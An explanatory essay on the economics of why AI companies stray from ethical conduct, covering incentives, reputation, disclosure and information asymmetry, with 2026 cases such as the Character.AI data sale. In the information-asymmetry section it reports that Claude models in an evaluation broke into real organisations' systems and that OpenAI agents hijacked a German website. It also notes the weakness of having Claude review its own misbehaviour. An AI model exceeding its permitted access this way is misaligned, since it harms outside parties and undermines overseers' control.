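# Why AI companies depart from ethical conduct: incentives, information, bias, monitoring and norms for engineers

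## What counts as ethical conduct by an AI company, and who can affect it

AI companies develop machine-learning systems such as chatbots, coding agents and driving software, and sell them or access to them. They decide how long to test a system before release, what data to keep, which risks to disclose and which customers to refuse. Those decisions can hurt users and people who have never heard of the product. Economists and business ethicists have long asked whether self-interest alone leads a company to make these decisions well. A common answer is that it does if the company looks far enough ahead, because customers and investors reward a company they trust and a scandal costs more than a shortcut saves. How far that holds for AI depends on what counts as bad conduct and who can punish it.

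### Three yardsticks for deviation

*Deviation* is conduct that imposes harm or risk on others and that breaks the law, violates the company's own published standard, or is something those affected would not accept if informed.

Each covers a gap in the others. Courts can enforce the law with penalties, but legislators write laws more slowly than technology develops. A published standard, such as a privacy policy or a safety framework, can go further than the law, but the company that wrote it can change it. Informed acceptance covers harms that neither legislators nor company lawyers thought of, but it isn't written down, so someone has to ask the people concerned or guess.

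Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) propose a test similar to the acceptance test in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI. They call a system responsibly developed if most people would consider its risks tolerable, given how severe the harms are, and would also find the evidence behind the risk estimates acceptable. The evidence condition matters because a company that releases an untested system has risked other people's safety even if the system does no damage. "Most people" is the weaker part of the test, since a majority may happily tolerate a risk that falls on a minority, so the definition of deviation refers to those affected instead. This is best read as what the affected people would broadly accept, because no product would pass if each of them had a veto.

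The same act can be judged differently under different yardsticks, as with the sale of Character.AI, a service on which users talk with invented characters. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform, user accounts and chat histories up for auction. Forty-two attorneys general, the chief law officers of US states and the District of Columbia, objected. According to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, the sale as first planned covered more than 21 million US accounts, and the chats include conversations with "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. A newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs, won with a bid of over $32 million. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer does not receive the accounts of under-18s, and a judge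 must still approve the deal.

California's attorney general says the sale of Character.AI chat logs is illegal under federal and state law. The company is selling them through a court-supervised procedure in the US bankruptcy code. The court has ordered a privacy ombudsman to review the sale, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Whether the sale is legal depends on the judge, who has not yet ruled and can approve, restrict or block the transfer.

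Character.AI's own standard is its privacy policy, in which it told users that it did not sell personal information "for monetary consideration". But the policy also permits the transfer of that information if the company changes hands. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that lawyers at the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that the company had updated it on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer.

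Informed acceptance is the criterion that counts most clearly against the company. When users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it replied that it would share nothing without their "explicit permission". But the contract signed in November makes the sale depend on a court order that lets the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The company says that this is not a sale to a data buyer, and that the information moves with the platform so that people can keep their characters and histories. Some users surely want that, which is a reason to ask them. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in. Nobody seems to have polled the users,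 so this judgement relies on inference from what the chatbot told them. Still, the sale looks like a departure from ethical conduct, even if a judge makes it lawful and the policy allows it.

### Different aims inside one company

The phrase "the company decided" hides the fact that owners, directors, managers and engineers want and know different things. *Agency Theory*, an overview from Newcastle University, uses the management scholar Kathleen Eisenhardt's definition, in which a principal delegates work and an agent performs it. The *principal-agent problem* arises when the agent's aims differ from the principal's and the principal cannot easily check what the agent does. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave the classic account of this problem in companies, where some people own the business and others control it, and named the resulting losses agency costs.

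A hypothetical AI company has a new model that it can launch now or after three more months of safety tests. The shareholders want profits over many years. The product manager earns a bonus for launching this year and may well have left the company by the time of any lawsuit four years later. The engineer who ran the first tests knows which ones the model failed, while the directors have read a one-page summary that the manager wrote. The company could therefore launch a model that its owners would have held back if they had seen the test results.

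AI practitioners who took part in a 2026 study also described workplaces that reward speed and measurable results over ethical reflection. The study, *Beyond the Algorithm*, concludes that ethical failures come less from individual indifference than from these pressures. Employees have an obvious reason to blame the organisation, so their accounts are better evidence of how engineers experience the incentives than of how much harm the incentives do. But some have acted on their discomfort, including Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He resigned in a public post in September 2026 and called for a pause in development. The AI companies used the post to advertise their own safety work, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

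Company leaders also disagree. In 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. A critic told Fortune (2026) that the directors who cared about safety have since left, as have leading researchers who shared their concern. In his view, the attempt to make OpenAI safer left it less safe. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, the company's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's benefit. A trust without a financial stake elects most of the board. The founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and employees get a separate class of shares that gives them a say on a few questions. The directors' duty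 to balance these interests does not determine which group gives way when they disagree.

Economists often set all this aside and treat a company as a single profit-seeking agent. Askell and colleagues do the same, though they say they don't find this assumption plausible. They use it because they think other motives, such as not wanting to hurt people, mostly make companies more careful, so leaving those motives out gives a kind of worst case. But a company can behave worse than the assumption predicts, because a manager chasing a bonus can take a risk that is bad for both the public and the shareholders, which a company pursuing its long-run profit would avoid. The simplification is still useful because it isolates the effects of self-interest.

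### Expected value, discounting and externalities

A company's *long-run self-interest* is the total value of all its future profits in today's money. Working it out takes two calculations.

*Expected value* is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of a $50 million fine has an expected cost of $5 million. *Discounting* converts future money into today's money, because money held now can earn a return. At 10 per cent a year, a dollar due in five years is worth 1/1.1⁵, or about 62 cents, now. A one-in-ten chance of the same fine in five years therefore has an expected cost of about $3.1 million today. A shortcut that saves $4 million would be worth it if the fine came in five years, but not if it came at once. The deterrence condition, p × d × L > G, makes the same comparison, where p is the chance of discovery, d the discount for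 delay, L the size of the loss and G the gain.

This sum includes only costs that reach the company. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. Askell and colleagues give the example of a court that buys software to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The harm from the software's errors falls on the defendants.

Much therefore depends on who suffers the harm. A *counterparty* is anyone who deals with the company and can change the terms, such as a law firm that can cancel its subscription. A *third party* is someone who has no dealings with the company but can be harmed by it, such as a pedestrian in the path of a car whose driving software fails. One product can affect both. For example, a Character.AI user is a counterparty, and a sister whose illness the user described in a chat is a third party.

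Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company's prospectus deals with harm to the public only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. This is true even of the gravest item, the warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which Nolan (2026) picked out in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The complaint is a little unfair, since a prospectus exists to inform investors. Chakravorti's examples of overlooked victims are a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills faded through reliance on an algorithm, and a Kenyan moderator who labelled toxic content for a living. Only the first is plainly a third party. The doctor used the tool and the moderator worked in the supply chain, so both had at least some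 dealings through which to object, however little bargaining power those dealings gave them.

### Who can reward or punish a company

A *monitor* is any person or body that can observe a company's conduct and impose consequences when it is unethical, directly or by informing others. Most of the actors around an AI company can do this to some degree, but they differ in what they see and what they can do about it.

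| Actor | What it can usually see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | The product in use, little of the testing behind it | Leave, pay less, sue |
| Investors | Accounts, filings, what managers tell them | Withhold money, sell shares, vote |
| Employees | Their own part of the work, at close range | Object, resign, report |
| Press | Court files, leaks, interviews | Publish, so that others act |
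| Outside researchers | Released models | Find faults and publish them |
| Evaluators | Whatever the company agrees to show | Test models, examine safety practices |
| Regulators and attorneys general | What the law lets them demand | Set rules, fine, sue |
| Rivals | Products, prices, staff they hire away | Match the company's care or undercut it |

The table has no row for third parties. A pedestrian or a wrongly flagged defendant can usually influence the company only through a court, a regulator or a newspaper. Rivals can punish a company for being careful as well as for being careless. For example, if the invented company spends three more months on tests, a competitor may take its customers.

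An actor's power over an AI company can depend on the setting. The State of Connecticut announced that a coalition of attorneys general had written to thirteen AI companies, including Character.AI's parent, asking for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. The companies could ignore the letter, but in bankruptcy court attorneys general can object to a particular transaction before a judge who has the power to stop it. Another kind of actor is the *evaluator*, an outside organisation that tests a company's models or examines its safety practices. Some evaluators have close ties to the industry and draw on the same pool of funders, and Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that this has reduced trust in them.

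At the end of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the American AI industry, and Meta, Microsoft and xAI are among the other large developers. Mills reports that Goldman Sachs expects more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over five years. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The rules are a patchwork of safety promises published by the companies, voluntary testing of some of their models by a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and laws in states such as California and New York. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for regulation and independent testing. Experts interviewed by the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, suspected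 them of seeking public favour before the share sales. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for years.

### Three causes of deviation

Suppose the invented company skips the extra three months and the model then hurts people. This could have happened in three different ways.

Others may not have known. The managers knew that the tests had gone badly, but the customers did not, and they would have gone elsewhere if they had. Economists call it *information asymmetry* when one party to a relationship knows something relevant that the other does not know and cannot easily find out.

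The company may have misjudged the failed tests. In that case, its managers wanted to launch and sincerely concluded that the failures were flukes, and their mistake harmed the company as well as the public.

Or the managers may have correctly predicted that the harm would happen and become public, and that the people harmed could not make the company pay enough to outweigh the profit.

We can tell these three causes apart by asking what would have happened if everyone had known the facts before the launch. If the company was hiding something, customers would have left and the shortcut would have been unprofitable. If the company had misjudged the risk, it would have stopped on its own. If the harmful choice would still have been profitable, more information won't help, and the remedy has to be a higher penalty or a smaller gain. Askell and colleagues trace under-investment in safety to much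 the same causes and add poor corporate governance, which is the principal-agent problem again and can contribute to any of the three. For instance, when an engineer's finding never reaches the directors, the company misjudges a risk that someone inside it understood.

If the Character.AI sale is a departure from ethical conduct, it is hard to attribute to ignorance. The contract is on the public docket, forty-two attorneys general have objected in court, and the seller has had to answer them. But the users lack a way to make a bankrupt company pay.

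## The argument that ethics pays in the long run

Unlike a bankrupt company, which has little left to lose, most AI companies expect to be in business for many years. Some people therefore trust these companies' self-interest to keep them honest. The argument has five premises: misconduct comes to light; those who learn of it stop trading with the company or penalise it; the company loses more than it gained; the company foresees this; and it acts on what it foresees. If all five hold, the company behaves well even if nobody in it cares about ethics.

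| Premise | Why it is plausible for an AI company | What can make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct comes to light | Millions of people use the product, staff move to rivals, courts can demand documents | Information asymmetry: outsiders cannot see the failed tests |
| Those who learn of it respond | Customers can cancel, investors can sell, regulators can fine | The people harmed have no dealings with the company |
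| The loss exceeds the gain | A damaged name hurts every product the company sells | An accurate calculation favours the harmful choice, because the loss is small or distant or because rivals make delay expensive |
| The company foresees the loss | It employs lawyers and safety researchers | Bias: managers misread the evidence |
| It acts on what it foresees | Owners want profits over many years | A manager's bonus rewards this year's launch |

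Economists who study product safety largely accept the core of this argument. As Askell and colleagues summarise their work, buyers who know how safe a product is will avoid a dangerous one or pay less for it. A company that also knows how safe its product is, and expects to deal with customers and regulators for a long time, should therefore invest in safety. But Askell and colleagues add that careful development takes time and money, and that a company may never recover the expense through higher sales or fewer lawsuits.

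### The deterrence condition

Suppose the invented company finds a flaw in its model during the first tests. Fixing it before launch would cost $40 million, including sales lost during the three-month delay. If the company launched without the fix and outsiders found out, it would lose $200 million through lost customers, fines and higher financing costs. The unfixed flaw would cause $500 million in harm to society. All three dollar figures are invented.

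Skipping the fix saves the company G = $40 million now but exposes it to a loss L with probability p. If the loss arrives in t years, the discount factor d is 1/(1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the annual discount rate. The expected cost in today's money is p × d × L, so a company that cares only about money will fix the flaw when p × d × L > G.

If discovery is certain and immediate, p and d both equal 1. The company compares $200 million with $40 million, fixes the flaw and ends up $160 million better off than if it had skipped the fix.

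For the fix to pay, p × d only has to exceed 40/200, or one fifth, so a one-in-four chance of immediate discovery would be enough. If discovery were certain but delayed, and the discount rate were 10 per cent, skipping the fix would pay only if the scandal were at least about seventeen years away.

The condition doesn't include the $500 million of harm. This is partly a strength of the argument, since a loss bigger than the cost of the fix is enough to make the company prevent the harm, even if it wouldn't have to pay for all of it. But if L fell to $30 million, the company would launch the flawed model, even though the harm would be more than twelve times the cost of the fix.

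The condition also rests on the assumption that a company is indifferent to risk. A company that fears ruin may be more careful than the condition requires, while one close to bankruptcy may be less careful, because it can't lose more than it has.

### How much a good name is worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing future customers is enough by itself to keep a seller honest. They assumed that no court enforces the seller's promises and that managers place no value on honesty, but also that when a firm cheats one customer, all the others hear about it.

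Even so, a firm can gain by cheating in a perfectly competitive market, where the price of a good product only just covers the cost of making it. An honest firm makes no profit at that price, so it loses no profit when its customers leave, whereas a firm that secretly sells a shoddy product at the same price makes a quick profit. Customers who understand this won't pay for quality they can't check. Klein and Leffler's solution is a price above cost. A firm that cheats forfeits the premium on future sales, so it stays honest if the present value of that income exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

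A premium of $10 million a year that lasts forever is worth $10 million divided by the discount rate, or $100 million at 10 per cent and about $33 million at 30 per cent. Ignoring fines and lawsuits, as Klein and Leffler do, a company would spend $40 million on the fix to protect this premium if it discounted at 10 per cent, but would launch with the flaw if it discounted at 30 per cent. A company might use the higher rate because it is short of cash or because its managers expect to leave soon. Doubt about whether the premium will last has a similar effect. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that a rival's better model eliminates it, the premium is worth only about $27 million even at 10 per cent.

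A higher price also makes cheating more lucrative, because the cheat collects the premium on every unit it sells before customers notice. Klein and Leffler show that a large enough premium still works unless cheating lets the firm expand its output by more than twenty times, at an interest rate of 5 per cent. At 30 per cent, their formula puts the limit at a little over three times. This is less reassuring for online products, because they can add customers much faster than a factory can increase output.

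Premiums also attract competitors. Klein and Leffler expect firms to compete the extra profit away by spending it on things they would lose if they cheated, such as advertising and a brand name. Assets that a firm could resell don't provide the same assurance. By this logic, an AI company's name is a better guarantee of its honesty than its chips, which it could rent to others.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, calculated how large the premium for high quality must be. A new firm has no reputation, so it must at first sell good products at the price of poor ones, and the later premium repays that investment. In the 1980 working-paper version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, the required premium equals the discount rate times the amount a firm would save by dropping to the lowest quality on the market. If the firm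 would save $40 million and the discount rate is 10 per cent, the required premium is $4 million a year.

The simple formula assumes that customers notice poor quality after one period. Shapiro mentions safety features as something buyers may find hard to judge even after buying the product. If customers notice the true quality only one time in ten, the required premium rises tenfold, to $40 million a year. A legal minimum standard limits how far a firm can cut quality, so a smaller premium is enough to keep the firm honest. In this model regulation makes reputation work better, although the two are often presented as alternatives.

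### What companies lose when they are caught

Reputational losses can be far larger than fines. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 enforcement actions that US federal authorities began between 1978 and 2002 against companies for false accounts. The companies lost an average of 38 per cent of their market value when news of the misconduct came out.

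They divided this loss into three parts. For a company worth $1 billion, the average loss would be $380 million. About $93 million of that corrects a share price that the false accounts had inflated, and about $33 million reflects expected fines and lawsuits. The remaining $253 million is lost reputation, the fall in the value of future business because customers, investors and suppliers will demand better terms. The reputational loss was more than seven and a half times the legal penalties. As Klein and Leffler's model predicts, it was also larger at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, which are promises that no court enforces.

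These figures describe only companies that the authorities caught. There were about 40 per cent as many enforcement actions as companies that restated their accounts, which suggests that the chance of discovery was substantial. But Karpoff and colleagues call such estimates very rough, and nobody knows how many companies falsified their accounts and never corrected them.

By contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental rules lost only about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original cases and more recent ones, and again found no significant reputational penalty. Wehrly worked on both studies, so the replication is not fully independent. In the recent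 cases, average legal penalties were higher in dollars but smaller relative to the companies' market value.

A likely explanation is that an investor deceived by one set of accounts has reason to distrust the next, whereas someone who buys paint from a polluter gets the same paint as before. Reputation therefore protects the people a company deals with much better than it protects third parties.

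The difference can reverse the launch decision. Suppose the invented company's $200 million loss divides between legal penalties and reputation in the same ratio as in the accounting cases. The legal part is then only about $23 million. If the flaw hurts bystanders and customers don't mind, the company stands to lose only the legal part, so a $40 million fix costs more than it saves, even when discovery is certain and immediate.

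Harm to customers doesn't reliably bring a market penalty. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. But *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint on incidents from 2012 to 2022, found no significant market-wide fall in share prices after statistical corrections that earlier studies had left out. Perhaps investors see a hacked company as unlucky rather than dishonest.

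Company filings suggest that AI harms follow a pattern similar to the one Karpoff found. US securities rules require listed companies to disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation.

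In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of that type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, and Alphabet gave no matching warning in its filings before or after.

The study measured what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them, so a missing warning doesn't prove that a harm cost the company nothing. The risks that companies disclose can also change. Before 2024, filings omitted the type of risk behind 85 per cent of incidents in which AI demeaned or discriminated against social groups, but since then they have omitted it for only 3 per cent. Allmendinger and colleagues could not isolate the cause, but new European rules and the spread of chatbots both fall in this period.

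### Whether trust wins AI customers

An AI company can earn a premium for trust only if its customers reward trustworthy behaviour. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Zou works for a company, Profound, but the paper describes its methods in full. Among people who ranked both products, 59 per cent trusted Anthropic's Claude more than OpenAI's ChatGPT, and 66 per cent trusted it more than Google's Gemini. Yet Claude was the main assistant of only 7 per cent of users, against 58 per cent for ChatGPT and 25 per cent for Gemini, so the most trusted product can have a small share of the market. Trust may be partly a result of use, since 76 per cent of Claude's users placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 per cent of people who knew of it but didn't use it.

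Zou also asked people to choose between hypothetical subscriptions. They valued a promise that no human would read their conversations at $11.20 a month, and a promise not to train models on them at $2.97. Price was still the most common main reason for a choice, at 38 per cent. Outside the experiment, only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60 per cent didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, so they could hardly reward a company for not doing so.

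Trust plays a somewhat larger role in two academic studies. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay for AI agents, with odds about 1.5 times as high for each step up in trust, but they didn't offer significantly larger sums. Trust may therefore bring a company more customers rather than higher prices, and it can still be worth protecting if each customer is profitable. But the study measured trust in AI generally, which can benefit a careless company as much as a careful one. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports an experiment with markets in which the buyer relies on an expert's judgement, as with a car repair. When the expert used an AI system, consumers were more likely to approach the expert if they could see the AI's objective.

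Customers can respond quickly when a company's conduct is front-page news, as a dispute in early 2026 showed. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the next day, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that American users deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often that Saturday as on the day before. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude.

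But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic also lost partnerships with defence contractors, and we can't tell from the downloads whether it gained more than it lost. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, a commentary, describes the boycott as a "rounding error" in OpenAI's business. It also points out that ChatGPT's share of the American mobile market had already fallen from 69.1 to 45.3 per cent in the year before, so not every user who left did so for moral reasons.

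Business customers may care more about safety, or at least about their own safety. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), based on a July 2026 survey of 3,003 American business decision makers, reports that their criteria for choosing AI products centre on accuracy, security and compliance.

Surveys by firms with a stake in the market disagree about what makes businesses switch:

- Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in 2024 that companies most often gave security and safety as a reason for changing models (46 per cent), just ahead of price (44 per cent) and performance (42 per cent), in figures that Willison (2024) quotes.
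- Dataiku, which sells AI software to businesses, reports that 55 per cent of chief information officers have switched models at least once, mainly to cut costs.
- a16z, a venture-capital firm, attributes much of Anthropic's growth among large companies to its use for coding, and finds that switching is becoming more expensive.

The gap between 46 and 44 per cent is too small to show that safety matters more than price. "Security and safety" also combines two things. A bank that wants its data kept secure is protecting itself, and may not care what the same model does to strangers. Overall, the evidence suggests that companies earn a modest premium for treating customers well, but it gives little reason to think that customers pay for the safety of other people.

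### Friedman and the critics of corporate ethics

The economist Milton Friedman would have objected that this standard of conduct is too demanding for companies. In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), he argued that managers work for the owners and should make as much money as they can within the law and ethical custom. In his view, a manager who spends the company's money on a social cause is taxing other people without being elected to do so.

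The argument that ethics pays doesn't conflict with Friedman's view, because it is addressed to the kind of company he describes. He also ruled out deception and fraud, so a company that hides failed tests from its customers violates his standard too. The remaining disagreement is about harm that is legal, disclosed and borne by outsiders. Friedman would leave this to legislators, which is reasonable when the law keeps up with the technology and companies don't write it, but neither is safe to assume for AI. His objection that executives are spending other people's money also has less force when the owners have agreed to a wider purpose. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its directors must weigh the public interest, so people who buy the shares can't complain that they had no notice.

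Other critics think companies talk about ethics mainly to ward off regulation, a practice known as *ethics washing*. Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, argued this in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018). Principles are easy to publish and often too vague to break, but companies can use them to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. This would undermine the argument that ethics pays, because a company could profit from looking trustworthy without being trustworthy. It would keep its premium and reduce L by delaying the laws that would punish it.

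Some evidence supports the suspicion that companies adopt ethical principles to avoid regulation. Alphabet's AI principles committed it to technology that would "be socially beneficial", but Allmendinger and colleagues found that its filings had warned in advance of the relevant type of risk for 66 per cent of its system failures and for none of its harms to society at large. This shows that Alphabet's public principles and its warnings to investors cover different risks, but it does not show why Alphabet adopted the principles.

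But some companies have asked for regulation. Askell and colleagues describe how Microsoft called for laws on facial recognition, because without them a company that pays for safeguards against misuse may never recover the cost. A cynic might reply that large companies want regulation because they cope with it more easily than small ones. Outsiders can't easily establish motives, so it is more useful to ask whether a company sticks to its principles when doing so is expensive. Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. It lost a government contract, and it could not have known that a million people a day would sign up.

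## Information asymmetry: what companies know that others do not

AI companies make most of their safety decisions out of public view, so customers usually can't reward a company for careful testing or leave one that skips it. They could reward Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon because the refusal was front-page news. Even when millions of people use a product, the company's misconduct may not come to light.

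### Hidden quality, hidden action and credence goods

*Hidden quality* is a fact about a product that the seller knows at the time of sale and the buyer doesn't. For example, an AI company may know that its model failed some tests, while a law firm considering a subscription does not. Another example is whether a model saw a public test's questions during training. If it did, a high score may reflect memorization rather than ability.

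*Hidden action* is conduct that the buyer can't observe, often after the sale. A company may keep conversations it promised to delete, or stop looking for misuse once the publicity around a launch fades. A customer would not discover this even by examining the model thoroughly before buying it.

A *credence good* is one whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea and gave the example of removing an appendix. A patient who recovers still doesn't know whether the operation was necessary. Much chatbot advice is a credence good, and so is protection against rare failures. If a model fails dangerously once in a million conversations, a law firm that uses it ten thousand times has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the failure. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which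 customers also can't evaluate directly. They add that customers could wait to see which systems fail, but that this leaves the public exposed in the meantime, which is worst when the harm is irreversible.

*Shared ignorance* is a different problem, because the company doesn't know the relevant fact either. Neural networks are hard to interpret, and nobody can test every possible input. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which its Claude models had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the test environment and left the internet open. The models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest break-in dates from April 2026, but neither company knew about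 the fault until Anthropic reviewed its records in late July, so Anthropic could not have disclosed the harm to outsiders before then.

A duty to disclose can only reveal what a company already knows, so more testing is needed where the company knows as little as everyone else. A badly designed duty could even discourage testing, since a company that never runs a test has no bad result to publish.

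### How careful sellers lose the market

Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that when buyers can't judge quality, good products can disappear from a market even though buyers would pay for them. His main example was used cars, because a car's owner knows its faults better than a buyer does. The same reasoning applies to three hypothetical AI companies that sell subscriptions.

| Company | Value to the customer | Cost to the company |
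|---|---|---|
| Careful | $100 | $70 |
| Average | $60 | $45 |
| Careless | $20 | $10 |

If customers could tell the companies apart, all three would find buyers, because each subscription is worth more than it costs. One sale by each company would create a total gain of $55. But customers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $60, even if no company lies. The careful company can't cover its costs at that price, so it leaves. The two remaining subscriptions are worth $40 on average, which is less than the average company's costs, so that company leaves too. Only the careless company remains, at a price of no more than $20, and $45 of the $55 gain is lost.

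The real AI market has not collapsed. Customers can judge much of what they buy, such as whether the code runs and how quickly an answer arrives, and Akerlof's model applies only to the qualities they can't judge. An AI company can also change its product, which the owner of a used car mostly can't do. A careful company can therefore stay in the market by cutting safety work that customers don't see and spending the money on features that they do. The more likely result is a market full of impressive products that are less safe than customers would choose if they knew how safe the products were.

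Akerlof pointed out that guarantees, brand names and licences can counteract the problem. Guarantees, brand names and the price premium in Klein and Leffler's model all rely on somebody eventually noticing a bad product. They therefore work better for a chatbot that writes bad code than for one that gives subtly bad medical advice.

### The launch decision when discovery is unlikely

The invented company's $40 million fix pays only if the probability p of losing $200 million at once is above 0.2. Suppose the managers estimate p at 0.15, because the harm would be scattered among many users who would mostly blame bad luck or their own mistakes. The expected loss is then 0.15 × $200 million, or $30 million. This is less than the $40 million the company saves by skipping the fix, so it launches the flawed model and comes out $10 million ahead on average, while society suffers the $500 million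 of harm.

Information asymmetry can also delay discovery. If the flaw took two years to come out, a discount rate of 10 per cent would reduce the expected loss to about $25 million, and p would have to exceed about 24 per cent for the fix to pay.

Once the company has decided to launch, each percentage point it takes off p is worth another $2 million, so it has a reason to leave the failed tests out of its published report and to restrict what customers may test. A heavier penalty for concealment could change the decision. At p = 0.15, the company would fix the flaw if discovery cost it more than about $267 million. But the penalty only helps if whoever discovers the flaw can also show that the company knew about it.

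### What executives don't know

The calculation assumes that whoever decides on the launch knows about the flaw, but the invented company's directors have read only the product manager's summary. Suppose the engineer's finding must pass through three people to reach them, and each passes on bad news four times out of five. The chance that the directors hear of it is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. They might approve a launch they would have stopped had they known, and later truthfully deny knowing of any problem.

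Sometimes a company holds evidence that none of its employees has read. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs in July 2026 missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these records in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records, using an initial scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found no other case as serious. Using Claude to look for its own misbehaviour is an obvious weakness, but no team of people could have read that many records.

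Executives can also influence how much their company finds out. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, took over a German website. Some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of similar activity, according to a Reuters report published by CP24, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that others inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. The account relies on anonymous sources and is disputed, though the quoted denial covers only the legal team. If the account is accurate, some people at OpenAI preferred that the company learn less, which would also have left it with less to disclose.

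### Why silence should give a company away

A strong objection to all this is that a careful company wants customers to know it is careful, so it will publish its test results. Customers can then infer that any company that doesn't publish has worse results. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) develop this argument. Economists call the result *unravelling*, because the companies with the best results disclose first, the next best then disclose to avoid being mistaken for worse ones, and so on.

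Suppose five AI companies have safety scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Each can publish its score or keep quiet, but can't forge it. Customers know the five scores but not which company has which, and they value each product at its expected score.

If all five companies, with scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, keep quiet, customers value every product at the average, 60. The companies with 100 and 80 therefore gain by publishing their scores. The remaining three average 40, so the company with 60 publishes too. The two still silent average 30, so the company with 40 publishes. The last company stays silent, but everyone can work out that its score is 20. If the AI industry works this way, Akerlof's problem disappears and customers don't need a disclosure law.

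The argument fails if customers can't verify the scores. Every company would then claim 100, customers would ignore the claims, and the careful company would again be unable to distinguish itself from the others, as in Akerlof's market. Customers can't verify many statements about AI safety either, such as a company's assurance that it tests its models rigorously. The same was true of some of the promises that leading companies made to the White House in 2023.

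Disclosure can also hurt a company by giving rivals useful technical details or giving evidence to people who want to sue. If publishing hurt each company as much as losing 25 points, the companies with scores of 100 and 80 would still publish. The company with 60 would not, because publishing would leave it with 35, while customers value the silent companies at 40. The worst company would benefit most, since customers would value its product at twice its true score.

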